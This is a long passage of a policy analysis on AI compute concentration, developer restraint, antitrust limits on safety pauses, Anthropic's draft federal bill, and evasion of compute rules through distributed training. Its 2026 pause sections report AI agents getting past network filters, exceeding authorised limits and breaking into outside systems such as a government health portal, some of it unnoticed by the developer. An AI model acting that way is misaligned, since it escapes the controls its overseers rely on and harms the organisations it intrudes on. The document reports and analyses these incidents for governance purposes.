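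Competition between cloud providers protects a company that rents compute most when chips are plentiful and the threat comes from one private provider acting alone. It protects the company much less against a government that can bind all the providers at once. If Hegseth's original ban had taken full effect, three competing cloud companies would have had to drop Anthropic on the same day.

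## Whether a few developers keep their commitments better than many

Developers can also restrain each other by agreeing to slow down or take more precautions, and watching for anyone who breaks the agreement. Economists have long studied the incentive to break such agreements in cartels, whose members agree to produce less to keep prices high, but are each tempted to produce more while the others hold back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI version as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by cheating. This is true of a single encounter, but developers that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to keep their word, because if they cheat now, others may refuse to cooperate later.

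### When restraint pays

Suppose n developers equally share a total gain of 1 in each period from holding back, perhaps because they spend less on the race, so each gets 1/n. A developer that secretly breaks the agreement takes the whole gain for L periods, until the others find out. Cooperation then ends for good, and nobody gains anything more. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next period compared with this one. It is close to 1 for a patient developer, and lower for one that is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

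A developer that keeps its word gets 1/n in every period, worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets 1 in each of the first L periods, worth (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). Keeping its word pays at least as well if 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^L, which rearranges to:

δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n

With five developers and detection after one period, δ must be at least 0.80. If detection takes four periods, δ^4 must be at least 0.80, so δ must be at least 0.946.

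| Developers | Lowest δ if detection takes 1 period | Lowest δ if detection takes 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.904 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.946 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.974 |

If a period is three months, a developer with a δ of 0.946 values a gain a year away at 80% of the same gain today, while one with a δ of 0.80 values it at only 41%. Five developers can therefore be much less patient and still keep their commitments if they catch cheats quickly. Having fewer developers helps because each has a larger share to lose, while the reward for cheating stays the same.

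Developers differ in size, and the one with the smallest share of the gain from an agreement is the most tempted to cheat. Suppose the five American developers shared the gain in proportion to the compute they used at the end of 2025, and cheating was detected after one period. OpenAI would then need a discount factor δ of at least 0.72 to keep its commitment, while SpaceXAI would need 0.90. A developer outside the agreement would be even harder to accommodate, because it could take business from all five without having promised anything.

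Concentrating compute keeps the number of developers small, but it doesn't ensure that broken commitments are detected quickly. Rivals can see a cluster but not what its chips are doing, so a developer could break a promise about training for months before anyone noticed.

A decisive prize for winning can outweigh these advantages. Suppose cheating also brings a one-off prize with an expected value of W, measured in units of the whole group's gain in one period. The condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n + (1 − δ)W. With δ at 0.95 and detection after one period, five developers keep the agreement only if W is 3 or less, and two developers only if it is 9 or less. Instant detection raises those limits to 4 and 10. With a larger prize, detecting a developer's cheating helps only if someone can also stop that developer before it wins.

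Developers also give less weight to future cooperation if one of them might win outright. If there is a 10% chance in each period that this happens and ends the cooperation, δ can't be above 0.9. If a breach takes four periods to detect, δ^4 is then at most 0.66, which is enough to sustain cooperation between two developers but not among three.

Experiments support the prediction that smaller groups of firms cooperate more easily. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports experiments in which people acted as firms and repeatedly chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes colluded, groups of three mostly produced about as much as theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five never colluded. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compares groups of two to eight with and without the chance to talk. Talking raised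 profits at every group size, and medium-sized groups gained the most.

Five AI developers are therefore probably too many to sustain a tacit agreement to hold back, but they might manage it if they could talk to each other. The experiments are only a rough guide, because the players soon saw the results of each round and nobody could win the market permanently.

### A race that happens only once

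In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) consider the extreme case in which the first team to build a transformative AI wins permanently. Because there is no later round, the other teams cannot punish a team that breaks its commitments.

In their model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s. A larger μ means that skill matters more compared with cutting corners on safety.

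A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team slightly reduces its safety level s, its chance of winning rises by the size of the reduction divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. But the reduction also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when es/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(ne), capped at 1.

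If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. If the leader took any more precautions, the second team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking.

The table shows the chance of disaster these formulas give when μ is 1 and e is 0.5.

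| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in every column. When enmity (e) is very low, however, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the best of many teams is likely to be more capable and so can take more precautions. If each team knows its own capability and μ is 1, five teams are safer than two when e is below about 0.09.

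The risk is also higher when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to keep up, and stronger teams respond by cutting theirs. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much skill matters. With two teams and μ at 4, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, about 5% if each knows only its own, and 12% if both know both.

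This is compatible with the repeated game, where more information makes restraint easier, because the two models involve different information. The harmful information in the race is about how capable rivals are, while the helpful information in the repeated game is about whether they are keeping their promises. An outside evaluator could publish only the second kind. A public register of everyone's chips would reveal both, because it would help verify a limit on training but also show each developer how close its rivals were.

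The race model supports concentration more strongly than the repeated game does, because disaster is less likely in it both when there are fewer teams and when the leader is far ahead. A developer with far more compute than its rivals could be careful without losing the race. But the only disasters in the model are accidents. It leaves out what the winner might do with a safe and very powerful AI, which is what critics of concentration fear most.

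### Commitments before the summer of 2026

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model parameters from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on how well their public conduct matched these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. For protecting parameters, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

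The scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company could protect its models well, say nothing about it and still score zero. The seven companies that signed first, which included most of the American frontier developers, did better on average than those that joined later. This is consistent with a few closely watched companies keeping their promises better than many would, but it is weak evidence because the first seven also included some of the largest companies in the industry, which had more staff to write policies and reports.

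Anthropic's pledge to pause is a better test, because keeping it could have been very expensive. From 2023, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards. A version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

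The race model predicts this behaviour, since a leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead. The repeated game also helps to explain it, because Anthropic's rivals had not matched its promise, so breaking it put no shared agreement at risk. The industry had only a handful of frontier developers at the time, which shows that small numbers aren't enough to make developers keep their commitments unless those commitments are mutual.

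### The pauses of 2026

Both leading developers stopped some of their work later that year. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

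On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI again stopped work, halting that run and then pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

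These pauses show that a developer can stop even when its rivals have not agreed to. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a product launch when it paused. But each company was responding to failures in its own systems, and continuing could have meant another break-in, lawsuits and more pressure from staff and politicians. The pauses are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop because of a danger that had not yet caused it embarrassment.

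When only a few developers build similar systems, each can learn from the others' failures. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems.

Compute contracts make a longer pause harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of compute in the eleven months to August 2026, often under multi-year commitments. Spread evenly over ten years, the full amount would be about $1 billion a week. A developer that had to pay whether or not it used the chips would lose much of that money during a pause, although it could still use some of the chips to serve customers or do safety research.

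### The September promises and what came of them

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed slowing AI development in three steps. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal risks by the law firm Holland & Knight, summarises them. Developers would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, and eventually governments would do the same worldwide. The limits could cover training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

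Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both at least partly kept their promises to admit evaluators, though OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman had promised. OpenAI could match Anthropic's promise quickly because it could see exactly what Anthropic had done. But admitting evaluators doesn't by itself slow a company down, so the company gives up little by doing it. No public evidence shows that any two developers have yet agreed to limit their training compute, a promise that would be much harder to keep.

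The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers more companies but is less demanding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems are fixed.

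The accord is voluntary and doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Görgen points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its promise.

That omission matters for the repeated game as well as for public oversight. If an auditor reports only to the company's own board, rivals won't learn that the company has cut corners, so they can't respond. The audit might still help directors who want to restrain their own managers, but it won't reassure a competitor that is deciding whether to slow down.

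Officials met the six signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The accord now has deadlines that outsiders can check, but as of early December none had passed. It would still fail the rest of the test in *Who Can Say No?*, since it doesn't require a named decision-maker, a measurable result or a tested stop.

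Detection may also be slow. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission mid-year. OpenAI did not notice, and researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce discovered it. If a developer can miss its own agents' behaviour, its rivals are unlikely to spot a broken promise within weeks unless someone independent inspects the developer's work.

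### Why competitors can't simply agree to stop

American antitrust law is an obstacle to the second of Amodei's steps. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without considering their justification.

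Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause might count as a restriction on output because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products. Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public.

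The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. Felstead considers a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and others then stop work on similar models. There is little risk if each developer decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement, but the risk is high if all of them sign a pact. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

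In a repeated game, restraint holds when developers make clear promises, check them quickly and respond if someone cheats. Felstead points out, however, that these commitments, checks and penalties would also prove to a court that an illegal agreement existed. A limit on training compute might be the easiest promise to verify, because it is a number, but it might also look the most like a cartel's production quota.

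A lawsuit could also be expensive even if the developers won. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials disagree. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination between leading AI developers to slow technological progress.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson says "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an exemption together. He thinks they want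 to keep out new competitors. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

The disagreement is partly about what the companies want to discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a 2014 government statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, and that current and former officials think existing law leaves room for work on safety. But the statement may not cover an agreement on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Lehane may well be right about conversations between companies, while Amodei may well be right about agreements to limit development or releases.

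Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Lent and Schwartz (2026) report in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched this service in July 2026, but in August withdrew a letter it had issued under the programme in 1987. A favourable letter might therefore be withdrawn while the agreement it was meant to protect is still in force.

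Felstead prefers a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. Developers that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He doesn't want a general exemption, because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. He is right to be careful, since the conditions that help five developers keep a promise about safety would also help them keep prices high.

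### Whether few developers also write the rules

A law would solve the problem of cheating only if the developers did not weaken it first. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups lobby more effectively than large ones, for much the same reason that they find restraint easier. If a favourable rule were worth $1 billion to an industry of five equal companies and cost $100 million in lobbying, each company would gain $200 million and might pay for the whole campaign itself. In an industry of fifty, each would gain only $20 million and would wait for somebody else to pay.

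Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a private standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would define how companies report incidents. OpenAI's own record is concerning. It learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

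The clearest case so far is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted. Politico obtained the text and reported it on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft among lawmakers. A spokesperson told AFP that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. It would also require developers to test those models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation.

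Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* says the government could stop a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use.

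Wiblin adds that the department would have to prove nothing less restrictive would work, and that the judge would not defer to its opinion. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. He also finds the wording unclear on whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent.

The draft would override state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents, which make up much of the AI safety law in California, Illinois and New York. It also includes a clause about states halting models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin notes that the leaked text doesn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep that power as the draft stands. He reasonably suspects that Anthropic meant to connect the two.

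*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, collects many opinions of the draft, which varied even among people who want regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and praised its provisions on auditors' access to information. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, because the draft gave the government less power to write rules and stop models. He also objected that developers would choose and pay auditors whom the government had not licensed, so auditors might compete to be the least demanding.

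Others thought the draft would be worse than having no new law. Nathan Calvin, another critic, argued that it would take powers from state courts while making the federal power very hard to use. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, criticized it from the opposite direction, saying its lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

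Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on 18 October in comments quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state law to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended judicial approval as protection against abuse but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage thresholds came from California law and it was probably time to reconsider them. Anthropic was also looking for ways to stop developers from shopping around for lenient evaluators.

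Cimino pointed out two improvements in the draft that some critics had overlooked. A court could halt a model that a developer used only internally, and developers would have to report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. The post by thezvi argues that an incident like the one at Hugging Face would not trigger any of the draft's provisions, because nobody died and the damage was below $1 billion. The post is probably right that a court could not issue a stop order, but the developer would have to report the incident.

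The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that in June Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework it had proposed. Critics said the October draft fell short of that standard. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the same ideas and said some members of Congress would not support a bill that did nothing to limit regulation.

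Anthropic also had a reason to fear a government that could easily stop its models. In February the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using its products. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June because of export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June. Requiring judicial approval would protect a reckless developer from the government as well as it would protect Anthropic from a hostile president.

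The draft shows that one developer can put a detailed bill in front of lawmakers without the public knowing. But that influence had limits. Within two days of the leak, Anthropic promised revisions, and lawmakers in both chambers were working on their own bills. Compute contributed only indirectly. Anthropic rented most of its chips, and its influence came from its money, its expertise and its position as one of the few developers that can afford frontier training.

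Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court. A judge would still protect developers from a vindictive president, but the commerce secretary could no longer block a stop order by doing nothing.

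## How concentrated control responds to shocks

Letting state attorneys general petition the court would help because only one official would need to act. But giving a job to more people doesn't make it more likely to get done if they all have to act.

### One large failure or several small ones

Suppose one company controls all frontier training compute and has a 5% chance of failing each year, perhaps because it goes bankrupt or a government seizes it. If ten companies instead held equal shares of the same chips, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, the expected loss would still be 5% of the compute each year. But the chance of losing at least half of it in a given year would be much lower. With one company that chance is 5%, because any failure removes all the compute. With ten, at least five would have to fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 0.006%, or once in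 roughly 16,000 years. Small failures would be much more common, with a 40% chance each year that at least one of the ten fails.

Ten companies keep much of this advantage even if smaller companies are more likely to fail. If each had a 15% chance of failing, the expected loss would triple, but the chance of losing at least half would still be only about 1%.

A shared weakness does much more damage. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that a single event, such as a war or an order from a government they all obey, stops all ten companies. The chance of losing at least half then rises from 0.006% to about 2%. Splitting the chips among a hundred companies would not lower this risk, because the same event would stop them all.

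However, a pact that works only if every member keeps it, such as an agreement to limit training runs, is more likely to hold with fewer members. If each member has a 95% chance of keeping it, the pact has an 86% chance of holding with three members and a 60% chance with ten.

| Members, each 95% reliable | Chance that at least one holds | Chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 86% |
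| 5 | Over 99.99% | 77% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 60% |

A shared weakness can make a pact more likely to hold. Suppose each of the ten members' total risk stays at 5%, but 2 points of it come from an event that hits everyone. The members then tend to fail in the same years, which leaves more years with no failure, and the chance that all ten hold rises from 60% to 72%.

The better structure therefore depends on whether a regime needs all of its members to survive a shock or only one. Some kinds of oversight need only one, since a single developer with its own frontier model can check a rival's claims and a single evaluator with good access can publish a warning. Restraint usually needs every member. One developer that breaks a training limit can restart a race, and a dangerous model can spread from one stolen copy, which is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor want defences that still work after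 a leak. Supporters of concentrated control are mostly thinking about restraint, while its critics want somebody left to object, so the two sides can agree on the arithmetic and still prefer different structures.

### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Real companies also depend on one another for chips, buildings and money. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) used computer models to compare how two kinds of network cope when they lose some of their nodes (members). In an even network, every node had about the same number of links, while in a hub network most nodes had few links and a few hubs had very many. Both networks had 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, and the study measured damage by the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes.

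Removing 5% of the nodes at random did not harm the hub network, because most of those nodes had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average path length. The hub network broke into small fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes, starting with the best connected, while the even network held together until it had lost about 28%. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% at random made no difference, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average path length.

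Compute has hubs too, such as TSMC and the cloud companies that serve several developers. It also tolerates random faults well. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, a run on 800,000 H100s would have a failure about every four minutes. Developers expect this and save their progress regularly, so a broken chip sets them back only slightly.

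The comparison with networks is loose, because Albert and colleagues measured whether nodes could still reach each other by a longer route. If TSMC stopped making Nvidia's most advanced processors, Nvidia would have no alternative supplier. A deliberate attack on a hub could therefore do more damage to the supply of compute than the network model suggests.

### A change of government

On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order that had made developers report large training runs. The revocation deprived the federal government of its best source of information about those runs, but it did not take chips away from any developer.

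The AI Diffusion Rule lasted an even shorter time. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued it to limit how many advanced chips most countries could import. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

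Both measures were vulnerable to reversal because the executive branch could create and remove them without Congress. Concentrated compute caused neither reversal, since the new president could have withdrawn both measures just as easily if fifty companies had shared the chips.

Concentration made the loss of the Diffusion Rule harder to repair. The rule could cover most of the world because American companies design most AI chips, and for the same reason no other government could easily replace it. The reporting duty was easier to replace. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 restored a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within the United States in January 2026, almost a year after the order ended. Reporting can continue as long as one rule survives, so having several independent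 lawmakers made it more durable. A federal law that overrode the states, as Anthropic's draft bill would have done for some duties, would remove part of that protection.

Supporters of the two reversals would object to calling them failures, because voters had elected a president who promised to revoke the order and because the ability to undo a bad rule is a form of oversight. This argument is fair for the Diffusion Rule, which had many critics outside the new administration. It's weaker for the reporting duty, which the government didn't replace, so it knew less about the industry it had decided not to regulate.

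A government with this much influence over chips can also suddenly cut off the supply. In November 2026, new American curbs on access to chips led lenders to pause billions of dollars in loans tied to Chinese firms, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. The curbs worked as intended and hurt the supply of compute. Concentration was a direct cause, because the curbs would have mattered much less if Chinese firms could have bought equally good chips elsewhere.

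Voters can limit compute too. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reported that many local ballot measures in the November 2026 midterm elections restricted data centres, and that the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4% in the sell-off that followed. A president can't revoke dozens of local measures with one signature. But the measures mostly affect companies that still need to build, so they could strengthen companies that already own large sites.

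### Training without a large data centre

Compute rules rely on frontier training needing one enormous cluster, but distributed training splits the work among many small sites. DiLoCo, a family of methods that Google researchers developed, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. The sites can then train over an internet connection of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

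Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, simulated a developer that uses this method to evade MIRI's own draft treaty. Each site holds no more than 16 H100-equivalents, so it does not have to be registered. The simulation assumes an ordinary internet connection and a time limit of about two years.

In the simulation, a run's useful compute is the number of operations the chips complete, multiplied by an efficiency factor, η, between 0 and 1:

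η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

The first term, η_H, is the penalty for letting copies of the model train for several steps without synchronizing, which is 2% to 10% in most of the runs. The second, η_comp, is the penalty for compressing the updates that sites send each other, which is about 1%. The last, η_act, applies only when one copy of the model has to be split across several sites.

Most of the loss usually comes from η_rep, which falls as the number of copies rises. Two copies may each find a good solution, but the average of the two can be worse than either. In the runs Rahman modelled, η_rep ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.

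Small sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model than it would like on far more data than is efficient. The last column of the table accounts for this by showing how much compute a well-planned run in one data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

| Target, in FLOP | Threshold it reaches | Hidden sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent well-planned run, in FLOP |
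|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | Above the EU threshold | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

In the first row, thirty-two H100s running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed complete about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in two years. An efficiency of 0.80 reduces that to 1.3 × 10²⁴, so two small server rooms could exceed the treaty's limit, which is the strictest compute rule anyone has drafted in detail.

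Evasion becomes much less attractive as training runs approach the frontier. A hidden run would need about 75,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. On the same assumptions, those chips could complete nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years in one data centre, so hiding them would waste about 97% of their capacity. The model from the hidden run would be about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used for GPT-4.

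Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. His figures don't support that for 2026, because the largest run in his results is equivalent to about a hundredth of the compute projected for the frontier in the middle of that year. He answers part of this objection by noting that developers often deliberately train small models on extra data because they are cheaper to run. That is true of moderate overtraining, but the model in the last row gets 51 times the efficient amount of data.

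The evidence is also stronger for small runs than for large ones. The largest published model trained with DiLoCo methods, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the limit in MIRI's draft. Rahman based the main efficiency terms on experiments with at most 16 copies, but the largest simulated runs have up to 250 times as many. He acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes the developer has more unique training text than anyone has yet assembled from the open web.

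#### Why a ban could make slow, secret training worthwhile

The two-year limit comes from a simple model of when a training run is no longer worth finishing. If chips, algorithms and budgets improve quickly, a run that starts later can overtake a slow one. The longest worthwhile run lasts

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates T is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed progress sharply, Rahman estimates it at 740 days. A successful ban would therefore give cheats more time, because their models would stay competitive for longer.

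They would also risk discovery for longer. Rahman thinks developers could still reach the lower thresholds even if fear of discovery cut the time to six months. The cheapest set-ups in the table would then fall short, and the developer would need at least four times as many chips. That is affordable at $1.6 million but much less so at $3.8 billion.

More efficient algorithms make evasion easier every year. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. On Rahman's figures, the hardware to train it secretly would then cost $31 million instead of $3.8 billion. If a treaty slowed software progress to 50% a year, the same reduction in compute would take nearly six years. Restricting research, as MIRI's draft would, could therefore give regulators several more years.

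#### What could still find a hidden run

Limiting internet speeds would work only if the limits were extreme. At 10 megabits per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $2.8 billion, but the average American connection is more than fast enough to do it for $31 million. Monitoring traffic would not help much either, because training updates need less than 40 megabits per second and a developer can encrypt them and send them at irregular times.

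Tracking chips from the factory looks more promising, because distributed training is so inefficient that an evader would need many chips. Timing a chip's replies to servers in known locations could also show roughly where it is, since signals can't travel faster than light.

Rahman would also limit the total memory at an unregistered site. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are together slower than 16 H100s but have about three times as much memory, which makes them very useful for distributed training. A registry based only on speed would miss them. Whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary police work would also help, because thousands of secret sites would need many people to run them.

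If distributed training undermined compute rules, the failure would be in monitoring that relies on large clusters as the only sign of frontier training. Concentration would not have caused it, since distributed training works by dispersing chips. The highly concentrated supply of new chips would help to repair the damage, but it can't recover chips that have already disappeared. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about a ninth of the chips Epoch AI believes smugglers have taken into China.

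### A fall in AI investment

Much of the money for new data centres is borrowed, and lenders became nervous in late 2026. By 25 November the main index of American chip shares had fallen more than 43% from its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). The cost of insuring debt against default reached record levels for Oracle, Alphabet, CoreWeave and SpaceX, which is Anthropic's landlord at Colossus 1.

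The most exposed companies are the neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips. They have to build and equip a data centre long before it earns anything, and they pay for it mostly with debt. CoreWeave, one of the largest, owed $47.5 billion at the end of September, with nearly $11 billion of it due in 2027, according to Globes' *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*. Its interest costs in the third quarter were $846 million, more than four times its operating profit.

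The Business Times reported that the price of default insurance at the end of November implied a more than 70% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 21% a year, four times the risk in the ten-company example. Insurance prices usually overstate the chance of default because sellers charge extra for taking the risk. CoreWeave also had customer contracts worth $132.5 billion, and its managers said they had enough funding for the next year.

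Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railroad age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In December 2025 he complained that three companies controlled two-thirds of American cloud capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

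Investment in AI is reasonably comparable in scale to investment in railroads. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate that American spending on AI data centres will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.24% for railroads from 1870 to 1890. Railroad investors suffered panics in 1873 and 1893, and after the second, bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many bankrupt lines into a few large systems.

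Telecoms followed a similar path for different reasons. A court case broke up AT&T in the 1980s, but mergers later put much of it back together. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* says that "scale won" in the thirty years after a 1996 law meant to promote competition.

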